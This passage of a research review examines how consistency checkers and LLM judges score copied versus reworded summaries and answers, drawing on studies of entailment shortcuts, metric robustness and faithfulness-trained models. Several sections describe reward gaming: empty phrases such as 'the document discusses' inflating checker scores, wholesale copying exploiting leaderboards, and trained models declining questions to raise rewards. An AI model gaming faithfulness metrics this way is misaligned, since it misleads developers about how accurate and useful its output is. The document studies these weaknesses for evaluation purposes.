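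This advantage is weak evidence that the opening makes a good summary. On the Everest article, lead-3 would report that most climbers fail to reach the summit, that they leave their rubbish, and that there are thousands of pounds of it. This summary would not be misleading, but it would omit the army expedition, which is the news. The clause-level oracle had the most problems of any system, but it also matched the reference summaries most closely.

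A judge could therefore have a good reason to rate lead-3 as more faithful than other extracts. The exact rates may not carry over to other kinds of documents, since the main study used only news. Zhang and colleagues also examined 23 oracle summaries of medical papers and found nine problems of the same types.

### What copying costs the reader

An extract can also be unhelpful to readers even when it contains no errors. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 queries to four search engines that write answers with citations. Human annotators rated how useful each answer seemed and checked whether each citation supported its sentence. The share of citations that did so is called *citation precision*. The team also used BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, to compare supported sentences with the passages they cited.

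| Search engine, early 2023 | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) | Similarity to cited text (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| perplexity.ai | 72.7% | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 4.62 | 28.6 |

Across the four systems, precision had a correlation of −0.96 with perceived usefulness and 0.80 with similarity to the cited text. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains both correlations, because copied text is nearly always supported but may not answer the question. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, the search results were mostly about biology. Bing Chat copied statements from these results and cited them correctly, so its answer was accurate but did not address the question.

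The explanation is plausible, but four systems are too few to establish it. The link between copying and precision comes entirely from Bing Chat. Among the other three, perplexity.ai had the lowest similarity and the highest precision. The differences in usefulness are also small, at most 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The systems also differed in many ways besides how much they copied.

Worledge and colleagues provide stronger evidence because their quoted and reworded answers drew on the same sources. Their annotators rated usefulness from 1 to 3 across 480 queries, including web searches, medical questions and requests to explain something to a third-grader. Usefulness rose as answers moved away from the sources' wording. However, the increase of up to 200% reported in the abstract is measured against a list of long search snippets, not a written answer.

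The comparison between quoted and reworded answers is more informative. When a quoted answer fell short of the top rating for usefulness, the paraphrase of it earned the top rating 65.4% of the time and the condensed version 89.6%. These figures exaggerate the benefit somewhat, because some of the low ratings were probably chance and would have risen on a second rating anyway. But the reasons for the low ratings suggest that the problem is real:

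- **Length:** Quoted answers averaged 57 words and condensed ones 33. Of the unsatisfactory quoted answers to medical questions, 80% were too long.
- **Missing conclusions:** One question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer identified an Argentine director and a British one in four separate quotations but never said "no". About half of the unsatisfactory quoted answers to questions of this kind stopped short of the conclusion.
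- **Unsuitable style:** An explanation of the Episcopal Church for a third-grader used the words "bicameral" and "synodical", because the source did.

Paraphrasing the quotations fixes their style but doesn't shorten them or supply a conclusion they leave unstated. The model has to select what to keep to shorten the text and make an inference to supply the conclusion, and it can make errors in both.

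Quoted answers are easier to check. Annotators took over 40% longer to verify a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one, and up to three times as long for the most abstractive answers. Worledge and colleagues therefore recommend quotation for work such as legal research, where mistakes have serious consequences and readers intend to draw their own conclusions, and a preference for copied text is reasonable there.

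But most readers of AI answers do little checking. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study of several conversational systems in which people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at roughly 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Participants were mostly satisfied with the answers, even from systems whose references were less accurate. When an extract leaves out the sentence that explained it, few readers are likely to open the source and find that sentence.

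## How automatic checkers score copied and reworded text

Few readers check an answer against its sources, so developers use consistency checkers to do it. These checkers usually score copied text higher than reworded text. Reworded text contains more errors, which justifies part of the difference. It is harder to tell whether the rest is a paraphrase penalty, meaning a lower score for rewording even when it is accurate.

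### From sentences to a score

Pham and colleagues turn an answer into a faithfulness score in four steps:

1. Split the answer into sentences.
2. Pair each sentence with the retrieved passages, cutting long passages into chunks at sentence boundaries.
3. Have the checker estimate the probability that each chunk supports the sentence, and keep the highest estimate.
4. Count the sentence as supported if that estimate is at least 0.5, and report the share of sentences that pass.

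Other checkers vary these steps. Vectara, for example, gives the whole summary a single score.

Splitting the source into chunks can favour copying even when the model making the estimates has no bias. The accurate paraphrase of the bridge story combines the closure, the cracks and the detour, which come from three different sentences. If a chunk boundary separates those sentences, no single chunk supports the whole paraphrase, so even the highest estimate should be low. A copied sentence always fits inside one chunk. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, rejected sentence-by-sentence comparison partly because a summary sentence may paraphrase several parts of a document. Their checker compares each summary sentence with the entire document.

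### Entailment models and shared words

Many checkers build on *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. To check a summary, they use the source as the premise and the summary sentence as the hypothesis.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) showed that models can do well at judging whether a premise entails a hypothesis by looking for shared words. In one example, the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor". Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, but in the premise the actor paid the doctor. A model that relies on shared words will wrongly label this pair as entailment.

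Their test set, HANS, contains 30,000 such pairs built from templates, and the premise entails the hypothesis in half of them. Some hypotheses rearrange the words of the premise, as in the example. Others copy an unbroken run of words, such as "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced", or a complete clause, such as "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". These last two kinds are verbatim extracts that mislead because of what they leave out, much like the misleading summaries of the Everest article.

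McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, a standard collection of about 393,000 labelled pairs. All four scored well on MNLI's test questions. On HANS they labelled nearly all the entailed pairs correctly, but in most cases they got less than 10% of the non-entailed pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT, the strongest of the four, got none of the pairs that swap subject and object right.

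The training data explains much of this. McCoy and colleagues searched MNLI for pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, and found 2,158 that fit the shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, only the premise contains a negation, which a model could learn to treat as a separate cue that the shortcut fails. Earlier research had found that BERT can tell subjects from objects, so it probably had the information it needed, but its training examples rarely required it.

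Adding 30,000 HANS-style examples, about 8% of the size of MNLI, largely fixed the problem on HANS itself, but the improvement did not always extend to new sentence types. In one test, the added examples included passive sentences that did not entail their hypotheses but none that did. BERT then got 0% of the entailed passives right, apparently because it had replaced the old shortcut with a new one.

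People do not seem to take the same shortcut. Crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy on a sample of HANS and did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs. Three linguists averaged 97%.

Seven years later, the weakness is still easy to reproduce. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT with ordinary training scores 9.5% on the non-entailed HANS pairs with rearranged words. A method for finding and removing shortcuts raised this to 54.3%, although the result varied by about 19 points between runs. Accuracy on MNLI changed by less than one point, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the weakness or the improvement. BERT is tiny by current standards, so these figures are better evidence about small checkers than about large language models.

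Removing the cue from the data is also difficult, because shared words carry information about support. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, was filtered to reduce overlap. Entailed pairs still shared the most words, with an average overlap of 0.41, versus 0.34 for contradictions and 0.30 for neutral pairs. Predicting the label from overlap alone achieved an F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, of 54% on the normal version and 40% on a harder one.

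### Checkers trained on synthetic errors

Entailment models transfer badly to summaries. Kryściński and colleagues tested an MNLI-trained BERT model on 503 summary sentences they had labelled themselves. Its accuracy, with both labels weighted equally, was 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Their own checker, *FactCC*, reached 74.2%.

FactCC was trained on examples that a program made from news articles. The program picked a random sentence from an article and labelled it consistent. It translated the sentence into another language and back, which changed the wording slightly, and labelled the result consistent too. To make inconsistent examples, it took these sentences and swapped a name, number or pronoun, or added or removed a "not". It also duplicated or deleted a few words at random to make the checker robust to clumsy writing.

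The inconsistent examples are also near-copies of the source, so counting shared words would not be enough to tell the two labels apart. But a model could do well by detecting any difference between a sentence and the article, since unaltered source sentences are always labelled "consistent". The back-translated sentences discourage this, but only for small changes of wording. None of the examples merges several sentences or condenses a paragraph, so the accurate paraphrase of the bridge story resembles nothing in FactCC's training data. Kryściński and colleagues chose this design because summarisers at the time mostly paraphrased single sentences.

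Later checkers use broader training data. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) describes AlignScore as a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on a range of tasks and MiniCheck as a Flan-T5 model fine-tuned on synthetic data. Variety should weaken any single shortcut, but a checker can still learn to rely on word overlap if supported claims share more words with their sources than unsupported ones do. A prompted language model has no special training in checking, so its preferences come from its general training and the prompt and are harder to predict from a description of its data.

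### Easy and hard cases

Ramprasad and Wallace put six checkers through a series of tests. They began by asking how far surface features alone could predict whether people had judged a summary faithful. A small neural network made the predictions from:

- word pairs shared with the source
- names shared with the source
- similarity between sentence embeddings (numerical representations of meaning)
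- the proportions of new words and new sentences
- the length of the source relative to the summary

They then sorted a separate set of summaries by how well the network did. A summary was easy if the network was right and confident, hard if it was wrong and its confidence wasn't especially low, and medium otherwise. Faithful summaries in entirely new words would tend to be hard, as would unfaithful ones made of the article's own phrases.

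All six checkers did best on the easy summaries and poorly on the hard ones. The measure was AUC, the probability that a checker scores a randomly chosen faithful summary above a randomly chosen unfaithful one. The AUC of two older checkers, QuestEval and SummaC-Conv, fell sharply as surface features became less helpful. The AUC of the other four fell less on the medium summaries.

We would expect this drop if the checkers rely on surface features, but it could have other causes. If a person mislabelled a summary, the network's sensible prediction would count as an error and the summary would end up in the hard group, where good checkers would also appear to fail. The hard group also contains both faithful rewording and unfaithful copying, so the drop could come from either.

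### Real corrections and harmless edits

Ramprasad and Wallace took unfaithful summaries that people had corrected with minimal edits and measured how much each correction raised the score. They compared this with the effect of eight kinds of change that should not affect it, such as paraphrasing, substituting synonyms, simplifying, reordering sentences and adding an irrelevant sentence from the source. They also tested adding phrases with no factual content. The table summarises the results.

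| Checker | How it works | Real correction raises score | Added source sentence inflates score | Empty phrase inflates score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | Generates and answers questions | Not meaningfully | No | No |
| SummaC-Conv | Entailment model | No | Yes | Yes |
| UniEval | T5 model answering yes-or-no questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlignScore | RoBERTa fine-tuned on varied tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
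| MiniCheck | Flan-T5 fine-tuned on synthetic data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o-mini | Prompted language model | Yes | No | Very little |

SummaC-Conv, UniEval and AlignScore were especially sensitive to harmless edits, and some checkers' scores changed more after a superficial edit than after a real correction. QuestEval was stable under harmless edits, but that is not a reason to prefer it, because its scores barely changed after corrections either.

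The added source sentences are the most relevant result for copying. In many cases they raised the score as much as correcting the summary did, or more. Some increase is legitimate if a checker reports the share of supported sentences. Suppose k of a summary's n sentences lack support. Correcting them all raises the share by k/n, while adding one supported sentence raises it by

k/n − k/(n + 1) = (k/n) × 1/(n + 1)

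In a three-sentence summary, adding a copied sentence should raise the score a quarter as much as correcting the mistake, and at any length it should never raise it more than half as much. The checkers therefore gave either too much credit for the copied sentence or too little for the correction. Either would be a problem if the score were used as a reward, because copying another sentence is much easier than fixing a mistake.

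The clearest evidence that checkers penalize paraphrase comes from rewrites that use negation. One summary stated that "The author mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day". The rewrite said that the author "did not realize" that the test "was not on the day they thought". The meaning is the same, but rewrites of this kind often lowered the scores from MiniCheck and UniEval, and GPT-4o-mini was somewhat sensitive to them too. The double negative is awkward even for a human reader, so the lower scores may reflect a difficulty with negation in particular.

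These edits come close to the matched pairs that a test for a paraphrase penalty needs. However, a language model wrote them, and Ramprasad and Wallace only spot-checked that the meaning was unchanged. They name GPT-4 as the rewriter in the main text and GPT-4o-mini in the appendix. If the appendix is right, the most robust checker scored its own rewrites, which may have made it look better than it is.

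### Phrases that say nothing

Ramprasad and Wallace looked for wording that might inflate scores by finding word pairs that were unusually common in the summaries each checker scored highest. These pairs included "the document" and "document discusses", so they tried adding "the document discusses" to every summary. They also tried a sentence saying that the summary was consistent with the document.

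SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck gave these phrases on their own scores more than 0.2 points higher than the actual summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the phrases to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a real correction did. This was often more than the gain from replacing a small summarisation model with a much larger one such as GPT-4.

Ramprasad and Wallace give two extreme examples, which they describe as cherry-picked. Adding the assertion of consistency after a claim about the PlayStation 4's UK release date raised its AlignScore from 0.33 to 0.76. Adding "The document discusses" after a claim that water has "structural memory" raised its MiniCheck score from 0.005 to 0.49. With a pass mark of 0.5, the first claim would go from failing to passing, and the second would still narrowly fail.

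This result shows that a checker can give a high score because of phrases that have nothing to do with whether the source supports the text. Since the phrases are not copied from the source, the result is not evidence that checkers favour copying. A model trained on such scores could learn to use similar phrases by trial and error.

### The prompted scorer's own weakness

GPT-4o-mini was the most reliable of the six, but it sometimes relied on information from its training instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with claims from Wikipedia articles and with versions of those articles rewritten to support a false claim. Given a rewritten article, a good checker should accept the false claim and reject the true one, which the article does not support.

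When the article was not genuine, GPT-4o-mini usually scored the supported claim higher than the unsupported one, but by a smaller margin than with genuine articles. It scored the unsupported claim higher in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for genuine articles.

A checker can be biased against copying when the source document contains a mistake. A summary that quotes the mistake is faithful, but a checker that recognises the mistake may give the summary a lower score. This problem should be rare for ordinary news and more common for fiction, myths or facts that have changed since the checker was trained.

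### Is there a paraphrase penalty?

A checker can reject reworded sentences more often than copied ones without any bias. Let e be the share of sentences that really lack support, h the share of those that the checker catches, and f the share of supported sentences that it wrongly rejects. The checker's overall rejection rate is

e × h + (1 − e) × f

A paraphrase penalty means that f is higher for reworded sentences than for copied ones. But e is also higher for reworded sentences, and that alone produces a gap.

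We can use the human labels in RAGTruth to see how large that gap could be. In those labels, e is 12.2% for authored sentences and 1.9% for copied ones. The table compares two hypothetical checkers.

| | Errors caught (h) | Supported authored sentences rejected (f) | Supported copied sentences rejected (f) | All authored sentences rejected | All copied sentences rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
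| Unbiased checker | 80% | 5% | 5% | 14.2% | 6.4% |
| Biased checker | 50% | 9.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% | 6.4% |

Rejection rates can't distinguish the two checkers, even though only the second penalizes paraphrasing. Real checkers have rejection rates in the same range. On answers to RAGTruth questions from four models, Pham and colleagues found that a version of MiniCheck rejected an average of 15.5% of authored sentences and 7.9% of copied ones. AlignScore rejected 7.7% and 5.2%, and for one of the four models it rejected slightly more copied sentences than authored ones.

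Pham and colleagues also looked for a preference within authored sentences. They took nearly 22,000 sentences that two models had written in answer to ASQA and RAGTruth questions, excluding any that the question alone supported. They sorted the rest into three groups by their ROUGE-L similarity to the closest sentence in the passages. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps.

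| Similarity to the closest source sentence | Average ROUGE-L | Supported, according to the reward's checker | Supported, according to MiniCheck-Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 0.27 | 74.8% | 73.3% |
| Middle third | 0.40 | 86.2% | 82.9% |
| Highest third | 0.57 | 91.4% | 89.2% |

Both checkers accepted about 16 percentage points more of the sentences closest to the source than of those most distant from it, so the preference does not depend on the five-word rule for what counts as copied. Nobody labelled the sentences in each group by hand, so this result can't establish whether the preference is mistaken. Human annotators in RAGTruth also found fewer errors as copying increased, so at least part of the gap probably reflects a real difference in accuracy.

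The same study allows a rough comparison between checkers and people. Human annotators judged one randomly chosen authored sentence from Llama-3.1-8B's answer to each of 250 ELI5 questions and found 33.2% of these sentences unsupported. Three checkers rejected between 22.5% and 29.5% of a larger sample of the model's authored sentences on the same question set. The checkers were more lenient than the annotators, whereas a strong paraphrase penalty should have made them harsher.

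That makes a large, general penalty for rewording less likely, at least for this model and these questions. A smaller one is still possible, because a checker that accepts too many unsupported sentences can also reject supported ones for their wording. On RAGTruth's human labels, the checker used for the reward had a balanced accuracy of 0.75, which is the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported sentences, so it could often make both kinds of mistake. Telling them apart requires human labels for reworded sentences or, without those, comparisons between systems that copy the same amount.

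### Why a perfect copier gets a perfect score

A checker should give full marks to a model that copies everything, even if it doesn't penalize paraphrasing. In *GO FIGURE*, a framework for evaluating faithfulness metrics, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) expect a document used as its own summary to score close to 1 and an empty summary to score close to 0. Such high scores for copying are a problem when people use these metrics to rank models.

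In the questions and answers published with Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, the company accepts this objection. Asked whether a purely extractive summariser would score 100%, it replies "Absolutely", and it agrees that a model could exploit the metric by copying the original text. It defends the leaderboard on several grounds:

- The leaderboard measures faithfulness, and summary quality needs a separate evaluation.
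- A model that simply copied would do badly at any other task people care about.
- None of the listed models had trained on the checker's output, although this might happen in future.
- Nobody should use the score on its own.

The first and last points are fair if readers follow the advice. The second is weaker, because a capable model can copy heavily when it summarises and still do other tasks well. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues compared an OpenAI model with freelance writers, and the model's summaries had almost six times the density of the writers' summaries. The third point no longer applies once a developer uses the checker, or a similar one, as a reward.

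Vectara's newer leaderboard makes wholesale copying harder. Vectara instructs models to keep each summary to at most 20% of the article's length, and some articles are now as long as 32,000 tokens. But a model could comply by copying the first fifth of an article. The prompt also includes the instruction "Do not infer", which discourages models from drawing conclusions that the text supports but does not state.

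Both versions list the average length of each model's summaries, but not how much the summaries copy from the source. Readers therefore can't tell whether a model achieved its hallucination rate by paraphrasing carefully or by quoting. Publishing each model's density beside its hallucination rate would show this, and would require only string matching.

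## Whether LLM judges prefer extractive answers

Consistency checkers only estimate support, but developers often ask an LLM judge a broader question, such as which of two summaries is better. In several studies from 2026, judges asked that kind of question did not favour copied text. But the texts also differed in many other ways, so the results rule out an overwhelming preference for copying but not a mild one. A small test that held the content fixed found a preference for copied text in one judge and none in another.

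### Old extractive programs against language models

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) reports the most lopsided result. The study compared summaries written by a language model with extracts produced by four older programs. LexRank and TextRank pick the sentences most similar to the rest of the document. SumBasic favours sentences full of frequent words, and KL-Sum picks a set of sentences whose word frequencies resemble the document's. Five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judged the summaries. Under the standard prompt, they read the document and both summaries and chose which summary was "better overall".

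Each judge made 1,000 comparisons for each program, which gives 20 pairings of judge and program. In 18 of them, the judge chose the language model's summary every time. In the other two, Llama-3.1-8B chose it over SumBasic's 995 times, and Qwen2.5-7B chose it over LexRank's 970 times.

A judge that used copying as a quick test of accuracy, as OpenAI's labellers apparently did in 2019, would have chosen the extracts here. These five judges didn't do this, but they could still have had a weaker preference for copying that the other advantages of the LLM summaries outweighed.

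One such advantage is coherence, because the four programs collect sentences from different parts of a document and can't write anything to connect them. The experts in *SummEval* also marked such extracts down for coherence, but not lead-3. Tapwal and colleagues accept that their judges were often responding to real differences in quality, such as better coverage and fluency. Lead-3, or an extract chosen by a capable model, would have been a stronger baseline.

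Length also complicates the comparison. The prompt asked the language model for a 500-word summary, but the documents were only 500 to 1,200 tokens long, or roughly 375 to 900 words. A summary of the requested length would be more than half as long as the longest document and longer than the shortest. It could include nearly everything important. It could also copy much of the source, so the comparison may not cleanly separate extractive from abstractive text. Tapwal and colleagues don't report how long the extracts were or how much the LLM summaries copied.

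Their other experiments suggest that length without content would not be enough. Padding one summary of a pair with redundant text shifted the judges' choices towards it by only 4 to 11 percentage points under the standard prompt. Extra content could have had a much larger effect.

Labels may have contributed too, though it is unclear from the account of the extractive comparison whether the judges saw any. In a separate experiment, the judges compared two summaries by the same language model. Two human annotators checked 100 of the document pairs and called more than 90 of them ties. Without labels, the judges split their choices fairly evenly. When one summary was labeled as a language model's and the other as a traditional program's, three of the five judges chose the same candidate all 1,000 times. Two of the three still did so after the researchers swapped the labels. This set-up can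 therefore produce a score of 1,000 to 0 between summaries of equal quality.

### Language models against human writers

If judges prefer LLM summaries to extracts, the reason may be that the summaries resemble their own writing. Comparing LLM summaries with human ones tests this more directly, because human news summaries are usually abstractive too.

*Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and GPT-4o mini as judges. Each judge chose the better summary from pairs of one human and one LLM summary. The summaries covered 286 CNN/Daily Mail articles and 276 how-to articles, all with human summaries of 95 to 105 words. The researchers asked the summarising models for about 100 words to match. They presented each pair in both orders and counted a preference only if the judge chose the same summary both times. They collected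 over 94,000 judgments.

The judges rarely chose the human summary. All but the smallest judge preferred the LLM summary more strongly when it shared less wording with the human one. Fang and colleagues measured this overlap by averaging four standard scores for shared words and phrases.

This study measured overlap with the human summary, not with the source, so its trend is compatible with judges that favor copying from the source, penalize it or ignore it. In the bridge story, the extract "The town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane bridge for repairs" is copied entirely from the article, yet the only phrase it shares with the accurate paraphrase is "Mill Lane bridge". If a person had written the paraphrase and a model had produced the extract, the study would have recorded a low overlap.

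Part of the trend would appear whatever the judge preferred, because as two summaries become more alike, a judge has less reason to choose either and their order in the prompt has more influence. Fang and colleagues saw this effect at high overlap. To get enough similar pairs, they had models rephrase the human summaries while keeping long phrases intact. One judge, Mistral-7B, consistently chose the LLM version less than 25% of the time once the overlap score passed 0.5.

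The general preference for LLM summaries still needs an explanation, especially since it extended to summaries from a model with only 1 billion parameters. Length is unlikely to explain it because the researchers controlled it. They suggest that LLMs may share a stylistic marker, despite differences in training, that other language models respond to. The preference could also arise because many CNN/Daily Mail references are poor, and human raters have disliked them as well.

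Larger judges produced the opposite result in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026). Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, summarised documents from five collections, which included very long texts, scientific papers and European Union law. Each model then scored the human summary and all five model summaries from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and ranked the six overall. The researchers discarded each model's judgments of its own summaries.

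The judges ranked the human summaries above the models' summaries 70% to 95% of the time. They scored the human summaries higher for informativeness and faithfulness. The gap was smaller for coherence and conciseness, where several models matched or slightly beat the human writers. Human annotators also preferred the human summaries overall, 66% to 90% of the time. On five-point scales, they rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' for informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 for coherence.

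Discarding self-judgments would not remove a general bias toward LLM prose, because the remaining four judges were also language models. The human summaries still won, so any such bias was too weak to decide the result.

The study also provides some indirect evidence against a preference for copying. The models' summaries followed the order of the source more closely than the human summaries, compressed it less, and used a less varied vocabulary. A judge that confused closeness to the source with faithfulness should have rated the models' summaries as more faithful. This evidence is only suggestive because Liu and colleagues did not measure how much wording the summaries copied, and a summary can follow the order of its source in entirely new words.

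They argue that asking for one overall preference mixes up fluency and content, which would explain why earlier studies found LLM summaries as good as human ones or better. This fits the contrast with Fang and colleagues, whose judges only named the best summary. But the two studies also used different judges, documents and references, and the larger judges' overall rankings favoured human writers too. Scoring four separate qualities may have influenced those rankings. Checking this would require asking the same judges for only an overall verdict on the same summaries.

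### Models trained to be more faithful

Comparing a model's answers before and after training avoids both weak extracts and poor references. Pham and colleagues trained four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on three versions of a faithfulness reward, all with a KL penalty. Two judges, Gemma-4-31B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, then compared the trained models' answers with the models' answers from before this training. The judges saw each pair in both orders. Ties and inconsistent choices counted as half a win, so a win rate of 50% means no preference.

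The table gives averages over the four models and five question sets.

| What the reward paid for | Reward | Copy share | Answers that declined the question | Win rate against base, Gemma | Win rate against base, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base models) | 83.5 | 34.0% | 4.8% | – | – |
| Share of supported sentences | 92.7 | 35.1% | 18.6% | 43.6% | 43.4% |
| The same, minus a penalty for copying | 90.2 | 15.1% | 30.6% | 34.8% | 30.8% |
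| Each supported sentence separately | 92.2 | 39.0% | 5.5% | 49.5% | 48.0% |

Every version of training raised the reward, but neither judge preferred the answers after training to the originals. A judge that equated a high share of supported sentences with a good answer would have preferred the trained answers.

The results are less informative about copying itself. Models that declined more questions had lower win rates, but win rates had no clear relationship with copy share. The models that copied least did worst, but they also declined nearly a third of the questions. Gemma rated the passages as at least partly answering 47.2% of the questions they declined. The models that copied most did almost as well as the base models, but their copy share had risen by only five percentage points. The comparison did not include a 9-billion-parameter model that Pham and colleagues trained without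 a KL penalty. That model reached a copy share of 73% on one question set, so including it would have made the test much stronger.

Pham and colleagues also gave the judges unusually careful instructions, designed to favour neither copying nor padding. The judges had to check each claim against the passages first and treat errors as serious. They then had to consider which answer gave more of what the question asked for, using clarity only to break ties. They had to treat quotation and rewording as equally acceptable and not reward length in itself. An ordinary request to pick the better answer has none of these safeguards, so judges may respond to it differently.

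### The same content, copied or reworded

None of the comparisons so far sets an extract against an equally good paraphrase of the same length. The closest in these studies is a preliminary test that Pham and colleagues ran to choose their instructions. They assembled 404 pairs that gave the same content once as a sentence copied from the passages and once in wording generated by a model. A judge with no preference should choose the copied sentence about half the time.

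Gemma chose the copied form 44.8%, 47.2% and 45.9% of the time under three drafts of the instructions. The researchers had decided in advance to keep the draft that came closest to 50%, so they used the second. With that draft, Mistral chose the copied form 62.9% of the time.

The margin of error for 404 pairs is about five percentage points, so Gemma's 47.2% is consistent with no preference. Mistral's 62.9% is well outside that margin. Mistral favoured copied text even though it was instructed not to reward an answer "for sounding close to the passages".

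Mistral's result looks more like a preference for the wording itself than a reaction to mistakes introduced by the rewording. If there had been such mistakes, Gemma should also have preferred the copied answers, because it was good at spotting errors. In another preliminary test, the researchers replaced a supported sentence with an unsupported one, and Gemma preferred the intact answer 99.3% of the time. If a developer used a judge like Mistral to label pairs like these, the preference data would favour copying by 63 to 37 with no difference in content to justify it.

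This is only one small test of two judges. Pham and colleagues do not report whether the two forms were equally long, or whether people confirmed that they meant the same thing. The test also can't show how either judge would respond to an answer made entirely of quotations, where missing connections and conclusions are a problem. But it shows that the preference for copying varies between judges, so a result for one model doesn't reliably predict the result for another.

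### Does the question decide the answer?

Perhaps LLM judges favour fluent LLM prose when asked about overall quality, but favour copying when asked only whether the source supports the answer. That would explain why the extracts lose so heavily even though consistency checkers give copied text high scores.

A judge asked about support can favour copied text even if it has no bias towards copying. In RAGTruth, human annotators found errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones. At those rates, a judge would choose the copied sentence 55% of the time if it followed the same rule as in the calculation for OpenAI's labellers, choosing a supported text over an unsupported one and otherwise choosing at random.

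The effect is larger for whole answers if a single unsupported sentence makes an answer fail. If errors are independent, an answer of five authored sentences would contain at least one error 48% of the time, compared with 9% for five copied sentences. The judge would then choose the copied answer 69% of the time. Preference data from an accurate judge of support could therefore reward copying heavily, even if the judge ignored wording. A judge asked about overall quality has reasons to prefer the authored answer, such as a conclusion that is missing from the quotations.

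There is good evidence that a judge's verdict depends on the question it is asked. Pham and colleagues also used Gemma to check whether the passages supported individual authored sentences, and told it to ignore whether a sentence was well written or useful. By this measure, all three versions of training reduced the models' error rates, by a median of 31% to 36%. When the same judge compared whole answers from these models, it found no improvement over the base models. The results differ partly because a model can lower its error rate by writing fewer sentences of its own.

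It is less clear that asking judges about support makes them favour copied text. The support check in that study covered only authored sentences, so it can't show how Gemma would have treated copied ones. When Long and colleagues had an LLM judge compare answers for hallucinations, it ranked answers made only of quotations above conventional ones. But Liu and colleagues' judges scored human summaries as more faithful than LLM summaries that kept closer to the order of the source.

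None of these studies gave one judge the same extract and paraphrase under both questions, which would directly test whether the question matters. The difference in questions is therefore only a plausible explanation for part of the difference between judges and checkers. It can't explain why Gemma and Mistral disagreed about copied text when they had the same instructions.

### Inside a judge

In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined what happens inside a judge as it produces a score. They had versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 with about 27 billion parameters score the 1,600 summaries in *SummEval* for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, using a separate prompt for each criterion.

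The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to re-express each judge's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then looked for features that were active unusually often on summaries that experts had rated highly, or on those they had rated poorly. They found between 42 and 87 such features for each criterion.

If a judge applied one general idea of quality to everything, all four criteria should involve roughly the same features. Haldar and colleagues split the summaries into random halves and selected features from each half separately. The two halves shared 86% of their features in Gemma and 83% in Qwen when the criterion was the same, but only 62% and 40% when the criteria differed. Changing the criterion therefore changes much of the internal activity that tracks quality, as the explanation above requires. Because some features still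 overlap, a general impression of a summary could still affect its consistency score. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not show that the judges use the features to produce their scores.

In the same study, the judges' fluency scores agreed with the experts' less than chance would predict, at −0.42 and −0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A simple model that predicted the experts' ratings from the judges' internal features reached 0.56 and 0.60. Haldar and colleagues suspect that their own instructions contributed to the poor agreement, because they told the judges to penalise formatting problems and every summary in the dataset is in lower case. The judges' reported scores agreed better with the experts on consistency, the criterion closest to faithfulness, at 0.64 for Gemma and 0.53 for Qwen.

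Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, traced how an error in a summary affects the rating. They used two models that other researchers had fine-tuned as judges, Themis (8 billion parameters) and Prometheus (7 billion). They had GPT-4o insert one error into each news summary. Some errors, such as a misspelling or a wrong tense, affected readability, and others, such as a swapped name or a reversed meaning, affected accuracy.

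Their main method was to run the judge on the damaged summary while replacing its internal activity at one point with activity from a run on the clean summary. They measured how far the rating recovered:

effect = (patched − damaged) / (clean − damaged)

If the judge gives the clean summary a 4, the damaged one a 2 and the patched run a 3, the effect is 0.5. The judge processes the error at the points where the effect is large.

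Both judges have 32 layers and worked in two stages. The early layers detected the altered word, and attention (the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text) carried the result to the end of the prompt by about layer 15. Later layers converted that result into a rating, which appeared at about layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. For swapped names and numbers, the effect of attention was concentrated on the altered word. Vasava and Jiang interpret this as the judge looking up the corresponding fact in the article, and conclude that the judges follow a structured procedure rather than a shortcut based on surface features.

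That conclusion is too strong when applied to copying. A swapped name both contradicts the article and departs from its wording, so this pattern could come from a judge that compares meanings or one that reacts to unfamiliar words. The study also excluded errors that left the rating unchanged, so it shows only how judges behave when an error changes their rating.

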